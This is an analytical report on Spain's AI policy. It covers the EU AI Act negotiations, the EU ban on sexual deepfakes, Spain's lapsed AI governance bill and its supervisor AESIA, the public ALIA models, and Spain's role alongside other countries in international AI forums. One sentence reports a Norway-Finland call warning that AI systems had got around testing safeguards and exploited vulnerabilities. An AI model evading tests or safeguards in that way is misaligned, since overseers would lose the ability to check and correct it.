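The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Chatbots and synthetic images mainly have to be recognisable as AI, and most other uses face few obligations.

In the second half of 2023, Spain chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, and so represented them in talks with the European Parliament. Carme Artigas, then secretary of state, led the final talks, which took three days and ended in a deal on 8 December. The hardest subjects were police use of facial recognition, which governments wanted to keep and Parliament wanted to ban, and general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy had wanted to leave those models largely to codes of conduct. The negotiators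 restricted police use, with exceptions, and agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models.

Sánchez's claim in Madrid that the EU framework dates from a Spanish presidency fairly describes the political deal. But the Commission wrote the proposal, the Czech presidency brokered the governments' common position in 2022, and the EU formally adopted the Act in June 2024, under the Belgian presidency. Spain's contribution was to bring other parties' positions together under time pressure, much as it later did as co-facilitator at the UN. Failure to reach a deal in December could have pushed the negotiations past the European elections of June 2024.

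The EU has since delayed parts of the law that Sánchez offered as an example. An amending regulation passed in 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*). De la Serna (2026) reported in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that the law reached its general application date with new transparency duties, but without the planned protection against AI tools used in employment and migration.

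In written comments from February 2026, compiled in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Spain backed German requests to let companies satisfy the AI Act by complying with other EU laws on their products. Spain's condition was that those laws contain the Act's requirements in at least the same detail. If regulators apply this condition strictly, the change would spare companies duplicate paperwork without lowering the standard.

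### The ban on sexual deepfakes

Spain's clearest success in writing AI rules is a ban in the same omnibus. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material.

Spain proposed the ban in January, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), after users of Grok, the AI assistant on Musk's network X, produced nude images of women and minors. France also wanted a ban, and Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act* described a working document of 11 February in which the two countries proposed broadly similar amendments to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices.

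Other governments were divided. Belgium and Slovenia supported Spain's aim, but Belgium did not want it to hold up the omnibus and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Ireland favoured a ban if it was carefully drafted. Finland opposed any new prohibitions because they could delay the law until just before August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to start.

The Commission also had doubts. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, thought existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were already enough to secure compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. France had the better argument. It pointed out that the Digital Services Act covers the spread of such material on large platforms and that criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done. Neither stops a company from selling an app made to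 undress people in photographs.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*, reported on 10 March that EU countries added the ban to their position at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the whole file. Under the Council's voting rules, a blocking minority needs at least four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population. These four represent about 45%, but without Spain, or any of the others, they would have had too few governments to block it. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* concluded that "France and Spain have won their case".

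Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament agreed on the ban on 7 May. Finland's concern about timing proved reasonable. The EU published the omnibus on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), nine days before the high-risk duties would have taken effect.

Madrid tends to omit France's role in the European ban on generating sexual deepfakes. The government's note, *Entrada en vigor de la prohibición europea de generar deepfakes sexuales* (2026), states that Spain promoted the measure. The law firm Linklaters gives a fairer account in *Spain approves draft AI governance law*, which credits Spain's initiative and French backing. Even so, the ban is much stronger evidence of Spanish influence than anything Spain obtained at the UN, because there was a dated proposal, opposition from identifiable opponents and a binding rule as the result.

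Romar García (2026) explains in *La UE prohíbe las IA que crean desnudos sin consentimiento* that the EU ban on AI systems that create nude images of people without their consent applies even if nobody publishes the image. Companies may not sell systems designed to make such images, and the ban can also cover a general image generator if its provider has not taken reasonable measures against foreseeable abuse. ChatGPT and Gemini remain legal as long as they have such safeguards. Organisations and people who use a system professionally break the rule if they deliberately make such images with it.

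Purely private use falls outside the ban. In September 2023, boys in the town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew and shared them. The ban would apply to the company behind the app, not to the boys. This is sensible because a juvenile court could sentence the boys under existing criminal law, while the app's maker had faced no comparable rule.

The maximum fine for a prohibited system is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Spanish authorities may be unable to impose it because Spain has not passed the law that sets up the procedure.

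### Who would supervise what

As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly in Spain without being copied into national law, but Spain still had to choose the authorities that enforce it and set penalties. The AI bill, formally the Organic Law on the Good Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence, would have done both in 41 articles.

It spread the work among existing bodies, with AESIA at the centre. The law firm ECIJA describes the division in *The Government approves the draft Organic Act on the responsible use* (2026):

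| Authority | Its part under the bill |
| --- | --- |
| AESIA | High-risk AI in critical infrastructure, education and employment; some biometrics; labelling and transparency; AI in elections |
| Data protection authorities | Biometrics, migration and border control |
| General Council of the Judiciary | AI in the administration of justice |
| Bank of Spain, the securities commission and the insurance directorate | Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, each in its own field |
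| Directorate-General for AI, in the digital ministry | Approval of the bodies that certify AI systems |

According to Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Good Use and Governance of AI* (2026), AESIA would also have supervised any system that the bill did not assign to another body, and would have represented Spain before the European authorities.

There are good reasons for this model. The Bank of Spain already inspects how banks lend, so it can judge a credit-scoring system in context, and a government agency should not supervise the courts. The drawback is that different supervisors may decide similar cases differently. The bill provided for a joint committee, chaired by AESIA, to agree on common criteria, but these would not have bound the judiciary's council or the independent authorities.

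People affected by AI would have had a single place to complain, AESIA's portal. A job applicant who suspected that a hiring system discriminated against her could have complained there, and AESIA would have had ten working days to pass the complaint on if another authority was responsible for it. Complaining would not have made her a party to any resulting proceedings, so she would have had little control over what the authority did next. Employees who reported their own company would have had legal protection as whistleblowers.

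ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill worried Spain's top data protection authority, who said that society must be vigilant.

### Fines for companies, warnings for the state

The bill had three classes of infringement. The EU Act caps fines for large companies at the fixed amount or the percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and for small firms and start-ups at whichever is lower. The last two columns show the maximum fine for two hypothetical companies.

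| Class | Example | Maximum | Turnover of €2 billion | Start-up with €2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very serious | Using a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €140,000 |
| Very serious | Not reporting a serious incident | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €60,000 |
| Serious | Selling a high-risk system without the required assessment | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €20,000 |
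| Minor | Missing the EU declaration of conformity | €500,000 or 0.5% | €10 million | €10,000 |

The Spanish bill set lower maximum fines than the EU allows for most breaches of the duties on high-risk systems. The AI Act permits fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The bill kept that maximum only for failing to report serious incidents and capped fines for the other breaches at 1%. A large company that skipped the safety assessment would have risked a third of the European maximum. The lower fines are hard to reconcile with Sánchez's language about tech oligarchs, but authorities could also have ordered a company to withdraw or disconnect a system, which may cost it more than the fine.

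Under the bill, public bodies would have faced warnings and corrective measures instead of fines. The exemption is defensible because fining a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another, but it means enforcement has to rely more on transparency.

The bill would have required each body in the central state's public sector to appoint an AI officer to write internal policies and check compliance. The state would also have kept an inventory of the AI systems it uses in electronic administrative procedures. The inventory would have had many exceptions, including defence, national security, critical infrastructure, and cybersecurity and fraud detection where disclosure could help attackers. A separate clause would have strengthened the secrecy of the algorithms the tax agency uses against fraud. Spain's regions run the hospitals and schools, so these duties, which covered only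 the central state, would have missed much of the AI that people are likely to encounter in public services.

### The bill needed 176 votes

The cabinet approved a draft of the AI law in March 2025 but did not approve the final bill until May 2026. Congress moved quickly at first. Its governing board sent the bill to the economy committee on 8 June, the official gazette published it on 12 June, and the amendment period was due to end on 30 June. In August, Congress's documentation service was still compiling background material for the committee.

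Some of the bill's provisions concerned matters that the Spanish constitution reserves for organic laws, such as fundamental rights and the electoral system. An ordinary law passes if it gets more votes in favour than against, but an organic law needs an absolute majority of the lower house, 176 of the 350 seats, in a final vote on the whole text. An abstention on an organic law therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

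That difference mattered to Sánchez. After the 2023 election, the two parties in his coalition had 152 seats, and 179 deputies voted to make him prime minister, including seven from Junts, a Catalan separatist party. If Junts abstained and his other supporters stayed loyal, he could still pass an ordinary law by 172 votes to 171, but an organic law would fall four votes short.

By the autumn of 2026, Sánchez could not count on Junts even for ordinary business. Mariola López (2026) reported in *Sánchez decidió adelantar las elecciones al confirmar que Junts tumbaría sus decretos* that he began to consider an early election when he learned that the party would reject his decrees, and that Congress defeated the government's housing measures the next day. He dissolved parliament on 5 October.

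Dissolving parliament ends every bill in progress. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills and 220 others, and explained that the next parliament will debate them only if someone resubmits them. The AI bill was among them. Caballero (2026), in *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario*, listed AI regulation among the measures that would not pass because of the early election.

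The bill never reached a final vote, so its failure can't simply be blamed on a lack of votes. The Popular Party might have supported it, since it mostly carried out an EU obligation, but this was never tested. The government lost fourteen months in the cabinet, compared with the four the bill spent in Congress. Perhaps it could also have put the choice of supervisors into a separate ordinary law, if lawyers had found that this part did not need the higher majority.

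The next government will find it easier to pass the bill. The PP won 133 seats and Vox 52, according to *Resultado de las elecciones del 29N 2026 en mapas y gráficos* (2026), together nine more than an organic law requires. Sánchez cannot reintroduce the bill, because a caretaker government may not send legislation to parliament. Feijóo could reintroduce it unchanged, rewrite it or postpone it. He will probably have to pass something similar eventually, since the EU obligation remains and the Commission can take Spain to court over it.

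### Sixteen months past the deadline

The EU AI Act required every member state to name its authorities and adopt its rules on penalties by 2 August 2025. The Spanish cabinet approved its final bill nine months after that date, and by December 2026 Spain is sixteen months late. Congress's own briefing for the committee, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), compares four other countries:

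| Country | Progress |
| --- | --- |
| Ireland | Named its authorities in July 2025; a fuller bill has been before parliament since June 2026 |
| Italy | Passed a general AI law in September 2025; its government approved a draft decree on the EU rules in June 2026 |
| Germany | Passed its implementing law on 28 July 2026 |
| France | Still debating its provisions in August 2026, as part of a broad bill on EU law |
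| Spain | Sent its bill to Congress in June 2026; the bill lapsed in October |

Many countries were late. In early 2026 Ireland, which had met the deadline, backed a German suggestion to extend it or to hold off on infringement proceedings. The draft omnibus said that companies found the Act harder to comply with than expected partly because countries had been slow to set up their supervisory systems.

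Spain presents itself as a model, however, so it needs to do better than average. In April 2026 Óscar López said Spain was the first country in the European Union in AI regulation. By then Ireland had named its authorities and Italy had a national AI law, while Spain's bill had not left the cabinet. López called Spain a pioneer during his campaign, after the bill had lapsed.

### An early agency without its full powers

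López had better reason to be proud of AESIA. The government approved the agency's statutes in August 2023, before the EU had agreed on the AI Act, and based it in A Coruña. Ministers often call it the first of its kind in Europe, which is true if that means a separate agency whose only job is to supervise AI. But Spain was not the first country to assign this task, since the Dutch data protection authority had opened a unit to coordinate the oversight of algorithms in January 2023.

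Spain's early start brought some practical benefits. A November 2023 decree set up a regulatory sandbox for high-risk systems, based on the draft European rules. Twelve systems took part, and AESIA later drew on the experience to publish guides for companies. Other countries have been slower, and the omnibus postponed the deadline for national sandboxes.

Supervision has barely begun. AESIA can advise companies, monitor the market and speak for Spain in European meetings, but the bill that listed infringements and set out the procedure for punishing them has lapsed. No fine by AESIA is publicly known, and it is hard to see how one would survive in court. The government planned for a staff of several dozen, which is small for an agency that would cover schools, employers, infrastructure and elections. The AI Act requires Spain to report to the Commission every two years on whether its authorities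 have enough people and money, and these reports will be a better guide to AESIA's strength than its founding date.

The agency also lacks full independence. It belongs to López's ministry, which funds Spain's own language models and promotes the industry the agency supervises. The EU Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently. The bill would have given AESIA "full organisational and functional independence" within six months, but that change now requires a new law.

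Meanwhile, AESIA has taken on work that doesn't require the power to impose penalties. On 9 April 2026 López presented its "ideas laboratory", with an advisory committee of about thirty people from universities, employers' groups, trade unions and the technology industry. According to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026), the group will spend its first year on the image and dignity of women, disinformation, children and the labour market. López also announced the Panel's meeting in Madrid at the event, saying it reflected Spain's vocation to be a pioneer. A think tank is a strange priority for a supervisor that cannot yet penalise anyone, though the committee may well produce useful proposals.

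The gap has become more visible since 2 December. In its note on the deepfake ban, the government tells victims that they can report possible crimes and ask for the urgent removal of images. Those remedies are useful, but they address individual cases. The new rule was meant to target the companies that sell the tools, and in Spain AESIA would most likely have enforced it.

### Children's rules that also lapsed

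Spain was already working on its own legislation on children when it launched the international coalition in July 2026. Under current Spanish law, children can consent to the use of their personal data from age 14, which in practice is the minimum age for opening a social media account alone. A 2025 government bill would have raised that age to 16 and made it a specific crime to spread sexual deepfakes of a person without consent. The bill was also the obvious place to include the ban on social media for under-sixteens that Sánchez announced in Dubai.

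elDiario.es' *Decenas de leyes en el aire por el adelanto electoral* (2026) and laSexta's *Las leyes del Gobierno que decaen por el adelanto electoral* (2026) both list the bill to protect minors on social networks among those that lapsed. A related bill, a reform of the right to honour that covered AI deepfakes, almost certainly lapsed too. The government sent it to Congress on 7 July, the day the coalition started in Geneva, and the justice minister said it would "give power back" to people over their own image, as Europa Press' *El Gobierno envía al Congreso la reforma del Derecho al Honor* (2026) reported.

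Three months after Spain had asked other countries to protect children from AI, it had not enacted either of the two national laws it had proposed on the subject. The EU ban on AI-generated abuse material protects Spanish children, and Spain deserves part of the credit for it. But Spain's domestic rules on children and social media were still drafts, so other governments had no enacted version to copy.

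### Public computers and the ALIA models

Spain has invested in AI as well as regulating it. Its national strategy of May 2024 set aside €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025, much of it from the EU's recovery fund. One of the strategy's main projects was ALIA, a family of public language models.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates ALIA and trains the models on MareNostrum 5, which Spain and the EU jointly funded. In January 2025, Sánchez presented the largest model, which has 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on text in 35 European languages and gave extra weight to Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Anyone can download and adapt it. The first planned uses were an internal assistant for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure.

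ALIA meets a need in Spain's public services. They have a legal reason to offer Basque, but the language has fewer than a million speakers, so American companies have little commercial reason to make their models write it well. A public model also lets agencies process tax or health data on their own machines.

ALIA does not put Spain in competition with the leading AI laboratories. MareNostrum 5 has 4,480 advanced AI chips, shared by scientists in many fields, while the largest private clusters already had more than 100,000 in 2024. General-purpose commercial models have also improved in smaller languages as a by-product of their growth. ALIA's value will therefore have to come from open access, data protection and careful work on Spain's languages rather than raw ability. The best evidence of that value would be figures on how many public bodies use ALIA and whether it serves them better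 than a free foreign model adapted to the same task.

### IA360, the 600-million-euro voucher and the AI race

The government's last big AI initiative before the election was IA360. According to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360* (2026), the plan should help the economy benefit from AI while putting citizens' safety first. It includes a €600 million voucher scheme to help small firms adopt AI. At the launch, Sánchez also called for a social contract, which would be a national agreement on how to deploy AI responsibly.

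The voucher is the largest sum in the plan's public presentation and 200 times what Spain gave the UN for its AI work. But Spain has roughly three million small and medium-sized businesses, including the self-employed, so an equal share would be about €200 each. A useful scheme would have to concentrate on far fewer firms. It would also need to pay for training and reorganisation as well as subscriptions, or much of the money would go to the foreign AI companies that Sánchez criticises.

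The social contract was a more original idea, and harder to deliver. An agreement between government, employers and unions could settle questions that the EU AI Act leaves open, such as who pays to retrain workers whose tasks disappear. A "country agreement", as La Moncloa called it, would also need the opposition's support, and Sánchez proposed it when he was struggling to hold his own majority together.

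Sánchez dissolved parliament two weeks after the announcement. Ministers could still carry out measures that already had funding, but the twelve months run until September 2027, mostly under another government. According to Caballero, the election also stopped the state budget, and the EU's recovery fund makes its last payments in December 2026. The next government would have to choose to pay for his plan from its own first budget.

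Sánchez said in April that Spain did not want to join the AI race. This spending, and López's statement that Spain also develops AI in order to be "competitive and sovereign", are compatible with that remark if "the race" means the contest to build the most powerful model. Spain is not in that contest and could not afford to enter it. ALIA, the vouchers and the public stake in Multiverse Computing are meant to make Spain better at using and adapting AI, and less dependent on a few suppliers.

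Even so, López's words describe the policy more accurately. A government that buys computing power, finances a national champion and subsidises adoption is competing with its neighbours for companies, engineers and EU money. That is legitimate, and a country that has built and tested models itself is likely to write better rules for them. But competing weakens the image of a disinterested mediator that Sánchez presented to the UN, because Spain has commercial reasons to want rules that limit American companies and favour open or "sovereign" alternatives.

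In October 2026, with the election already called, the government's international advisory council on AI declared its support for the Spanish approach. Its members are experts with reputations to protect, so their approval is some evidence that Spain leads in AI governance. But it is weak evidence, because the government appoints them.

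## Rival powers, rival forums and critics in Spain

American and Chinese companies build most of the systems that the Panel studies, so rules based on its work would achieve little without cooperation from Washington or Beijing. The United States objects to the UN's role in governing AI, while China supports it for reasons that have little to do with Spain. Other governments have done more than Spain to get leaders or companies to sign specific promises. Sánchez's critics in Spain say he took up AI to escape his domestic troubles.

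### The American objection

The consensus that Spain and Costa Rica had negotiated broke down in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members and the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* noted that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members cast no vote, so the result is better evidence of American isolation than of enthusiasm for the Panel.

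Ukraine abstained because of Russia's nominee, not because of the UN's powers. Its delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the nominee because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The British delegate urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. The members settled part of this in Madrid two months later.

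The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", the Star Tribune reported. In New Delhi the same month, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

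Taken literally, the objection is wrong, because neither body can regulate or dictate anything. The Assembly had also approved the same mandate without a vote six months earlier. But American officials have some reason to expect the UN's role to grow. The Global Dialogue's co-chairs have to look for "common understandings" among governments, and by November Guterres was asking for a worldwide framework with independent oversight.

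Speaking after the vote for both Spain and Costa Rica, Spain's delegate replied that AI created an interdependence that required rules "that no State can build by itself". According to La Moncloa, Sánchez said in Madrid that the Panel strengthened a multilateral system "under attack". Both remarks explain why Spain needs international rules but give the United States little reason to accept them.

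The US government has preferred to deal with AI companies directly. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

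The accord has deadlines and covers most of the leading American developers, though it is not a law. Spain's work at the UN has produced nothing comparable. Other countries may benefit from safer models under the accord but will have little say in what counts as safe.

The United States still joins some international discussions of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in a meeting on AI safety that Emmanuel Macron hosted in November (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Two weeks later the UN expected a senior American diplomat at a summit in Barbados (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). American officials seem willing to talk about AI as long as the UN gains no authority over it.

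### China's support and a divided committee

China has good reason to prefer the UN, because most member states are developing countries and China usually sides with them in negotiations. In February it voted for the Panel's members and asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". allAfrica (2026) reported that the Panel published a thematic brief on that subject in November. The whole G77 had asked for the same thing, so the brief is weak evidence of Chinese influence in particular. Oweke notes that thematic briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than the yearly report.

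In October 2026 China released a document called "Global Governance: Xiong'an Vision". According to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), it calls for AI regulation centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Such cooperation also suits Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open models and want users abroad. In July 2025 China had also proposed another possible forum, a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Through it, China could offer poorer countries models, training and perhaps computing power on a scale that Spain could not match.

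In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the United States and the European Union had objected.

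Mills presents the vote as part of a Chinese push for UN rules, but Russia wrote the draft resolution. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), describes the draft as supporting the work of the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

EU members usually vote together on such drafts, so Spain most likely opposed the resolution, even though the text supported two bodies Spain had helped to create. That would not mean Spain had turned against them, since European governments may have distrusted the sponsor or feared that a new text would reopen a mandate they had already settled.

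Even so, the result is a bad sign for the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue. Fifteen months after the founding resolution passed without a vote, 57 governments voted against a text that, at least by Russia's account, supported the bodies they had agreed to create. Spain's skilled mediation helped in 2025 but did not keep the subject out of the wider conflict between Russia and the West.

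### What other hosts obtained

Britain started the main series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. South Korea, France and India followed, and Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The United States and China were again among the signatories in New Delhi in February 2026, when more than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration.

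The host of a summit chooses its subject. Britain called its meeting a "safety" summit, France chose "action" and India chose "impact", and each name reflected what the host wanted to discuss. Spain could make a speech in Madrid but could not choose the subject, because the Panel's members set their own agenda, as they should.

Britain also gained a longer-lasting role through the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley governments commissioned. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, chairs the report. More than 100 experts contribute, and around 30 countries, including Spain, have nominated advisers. The second edition came out in February 2026, the month the Assembly appointed the Panel.

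Both projects summarise research on what AI can do and how it can go wrong. The Panel covers a broader subject, including AI's benefits and social effects, and has a mandate from the whole UN membership. The Safety Report is backed by more experience and a dedicated staff. Bengio's role in both should help avoid contradictions, but governments may eventually ask why they need two reports.

A country that wants influence probably gains more by paying for staff than by offering a venue. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, more than thirty times Spain's contribution to the UN's AI work. The institute tests advanced models, some before release, so companies have a practical reason to deal with London that they do not have with Madrid.

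Norway and Finland, two smaller countries, needed much less money to publish a call on 21 September 2026 for control of frontier models, the most capable ones. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Sánchez was among the first signatories, who came from 21 countries and the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

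The signatories wanted mandatory tests before a model's release, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI passed agreed thresholds. That is far more specific than anything Sánchez proposed in Madrid. By November, 32 states had signed. Spain signed this text instead of writing it, and its size does not explain why, since Norway and Finland together have less than a quarter of its population.

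France obtained commitments from the companies themselves. At Macron's meeting on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down even during training or internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a common format and to set up rapid warning systems.

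Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the declaration. Stanciuc reported that it contains no shared limits on acceptable risk and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles to enter markets. If the EU adopted that idea, companies that want access to its market would have a reason to comply.

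Spain was not one of the nine governments that signed on the day, but it may have joined later, since 18 had signed by 23 November. Sánchez may have been absent because he was in the middle of an election campaign. The declaration's list of the earlier efforts it builds on is more telling than Spain's absence, because it includes the G7, the Seoul summit, a Security Council meeting and the call by Norway and Finland, but not the Panel or the Global Dialogue.

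| Sponsor | What it put in | What it obtained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, from 2023 | First AI summit, a testing institute and a report secretariat | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU; a continuing role in the Safety Report |
| India, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Voluntary declaration by more than 80 countries |
| Spain, April 2026 | Venue for the Panel, plus €3 million for the UN's AI work | Working procedures for the Panel and publicity for Spain |
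| Switzerland, July 2026 | Geneva as the seat of the first Global Dialogue | Delegations from 163 countries; Switzerland is also due to host the next AI summit |
| Norway and Finland, September 2026 | A short text and diplomatic effort | Support from 32 states and the European Commission |
| France, November 2026 | A meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and experts | Safety promises from governments and companies |

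Britain wants to try again in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global AI agreement there. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain would bring international AI standards to the group. The United States and China are members. Spain normally attends as a permanent guest, so it could contribute to an agreement but would have less influence than a member.

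The UN's advantage over all these forums is that any country can take part without an invitation. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. Spain deserves some credit for their participation because its ambassador helped negotiate the forum. Open forums and small groups that include the main developers can complement each other, but so far the specific promises have come from the small groups.

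### Is AI a refuge for Sánchez?

The sharpest domestic criticism came from the right-wing newspaper Libertad Digital when Sánchez presented IA360. In *Sánchez se refugia ahora en la IA* ("Sánchez now takes refuge in AI"), Barquin (2026) wrote that Sánchez had found in AI "a new terrain" for his political message. A related article described his trip to New York as fleeing from Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. These charges came from the newspaper itself, not from an opposition party.

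The timing gives it some support, since Sánchez announced IA360 only two weeks before he dissolved parliament. He had promised to meet unions and employers in October to work on a social contract for AI, but by then the country was preparing for an election. Denouncing "tecnoligarcas" (tech oligarchs) also gave him unpopular opponents who were not running in the election.

The charge fits the UN work much less well. Spain's ambassador took on the negotiation of the founding resolution in November 2024, a year after Spanish officials had led the talks on the EU AI Act. Most of this was slow diplomacy that few voters noticed. Sánchez probably used a serious, long-running policy for electoral purposes in September, but that is common and does not mean the policy was insincere.

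His justification was that a change on this scale needs "clear rules, decided by everyone". He also asked for a "great national agreement" on AI. An agreement with his opponents would have been the best answer to the accusation of self-interest, because he would have had to share the credit, but the appeal was hard to take seriously so close to an election.

Some companies prefer to regulate themselves, and many European ones think the EU's rules arrived too fast and were too hard to follow. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years, and it later granted much of that delay. Pavel Durov's quarrel with Sánchez included a real argument as well as insults. He warned that age checks could lead platforms to identify every user, and that making executives personally liable would push them to remove lawful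 posts.

Sánchez replied in September that he did not trust self-regulation, because the incentives of the few people who control these industries would never match the public interest. This is a fair answer to companies that want no outside supervision, but he did not answer Durov's point about privacy or explain how a small firm should cope with several overlapping sets of rules.

The reply also overstates how united the industry is. In Paris, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted the principle of independent testing and promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The companies may not keep those promises, but Macron obtained them by inviting their leaders. Sánchez spent much of the year attacking technology owners and is not known to have obtained similar commitments.

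### What a new government could keep

Parts of Sánchez's AI policy do not depend on him staying in office. The EU AI Act applies whoever governs, and the PP has shown it can support regulation. Galicia, which the party runs, passed its own AI law in 2025. When Sánchez announced a plan to keep children under sixteen off social media, the PP backed the plan and said it had proposed the idea first, while Vox opposed it.

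The UN projects are more vulnerable because they depend on money and goodwill. Vox has campaigned for years against the UN's 2030 Agenda and presents such programmes as foreign interference. If Feijóo needs to offer his partner a small concession, he could easily cut the contribution to the Valencia lab. But the PP governs the Valencia region, which would lose a UN office.

The tone will probably change more than the law. A PP government has little reason to continue Sánchez's campaign against American technology owners, and Vox has even less. Ending the campaign could make Spain more acceptable to Washington as a mediator, but it would also remove most of the political energy behind the bid. The outgoing government proposed a national agreement that could have protected the policy from a change of power, but never secured one.

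### Guterres's call for safeguards within a year

On 23 November 2026, six days before the Spanish election, Guterres asked member states at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries that lack the means to apply these measures would get help.

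Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to learn from one another's serious incidents and near misses. Amandeep Singh Gill had said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Many would start almost from nothing, since low-income countries have a total of six cyber incident response teams, compared with 500 in rich countries.

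Barbados, a co-host with fewer than 300,000 people, used its position to demand that a country buying access to an AI model be able to cut it off in an emergency. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said this "has to be a condition of the sale". Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that cannot afford their own. The summit produced a call to action, not a negotiated agreement.

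Spain had no visible part in any of this. UN News's accounts of the summit mention Barbados, Norway, Finland, France, the United States and China, but not Spain. Its connection is indirect. Sánchez had signed the call by Norway and Finland, which asks for many of the same safeguards and also raises the possibility of a body to verify compliance. Spain also helped to create the Global Dialogue and the Panel. The day after Bridgetown, Guterres told the Security Council that these were the means to build cooperation on AI: "We must use them", he said, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

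The deadline is in November 2027, the same year as the next Global Dialogue and the review of the Compact. Guterres's successor will have to persuade governments that the framework is worth negotiating. If they agree, the president of the General Assembly may again appoint two ambassadors to draft the text. Spain's mission has done that job recently, but if Feijóo forms a government, that government would have to want Spain to do it again.
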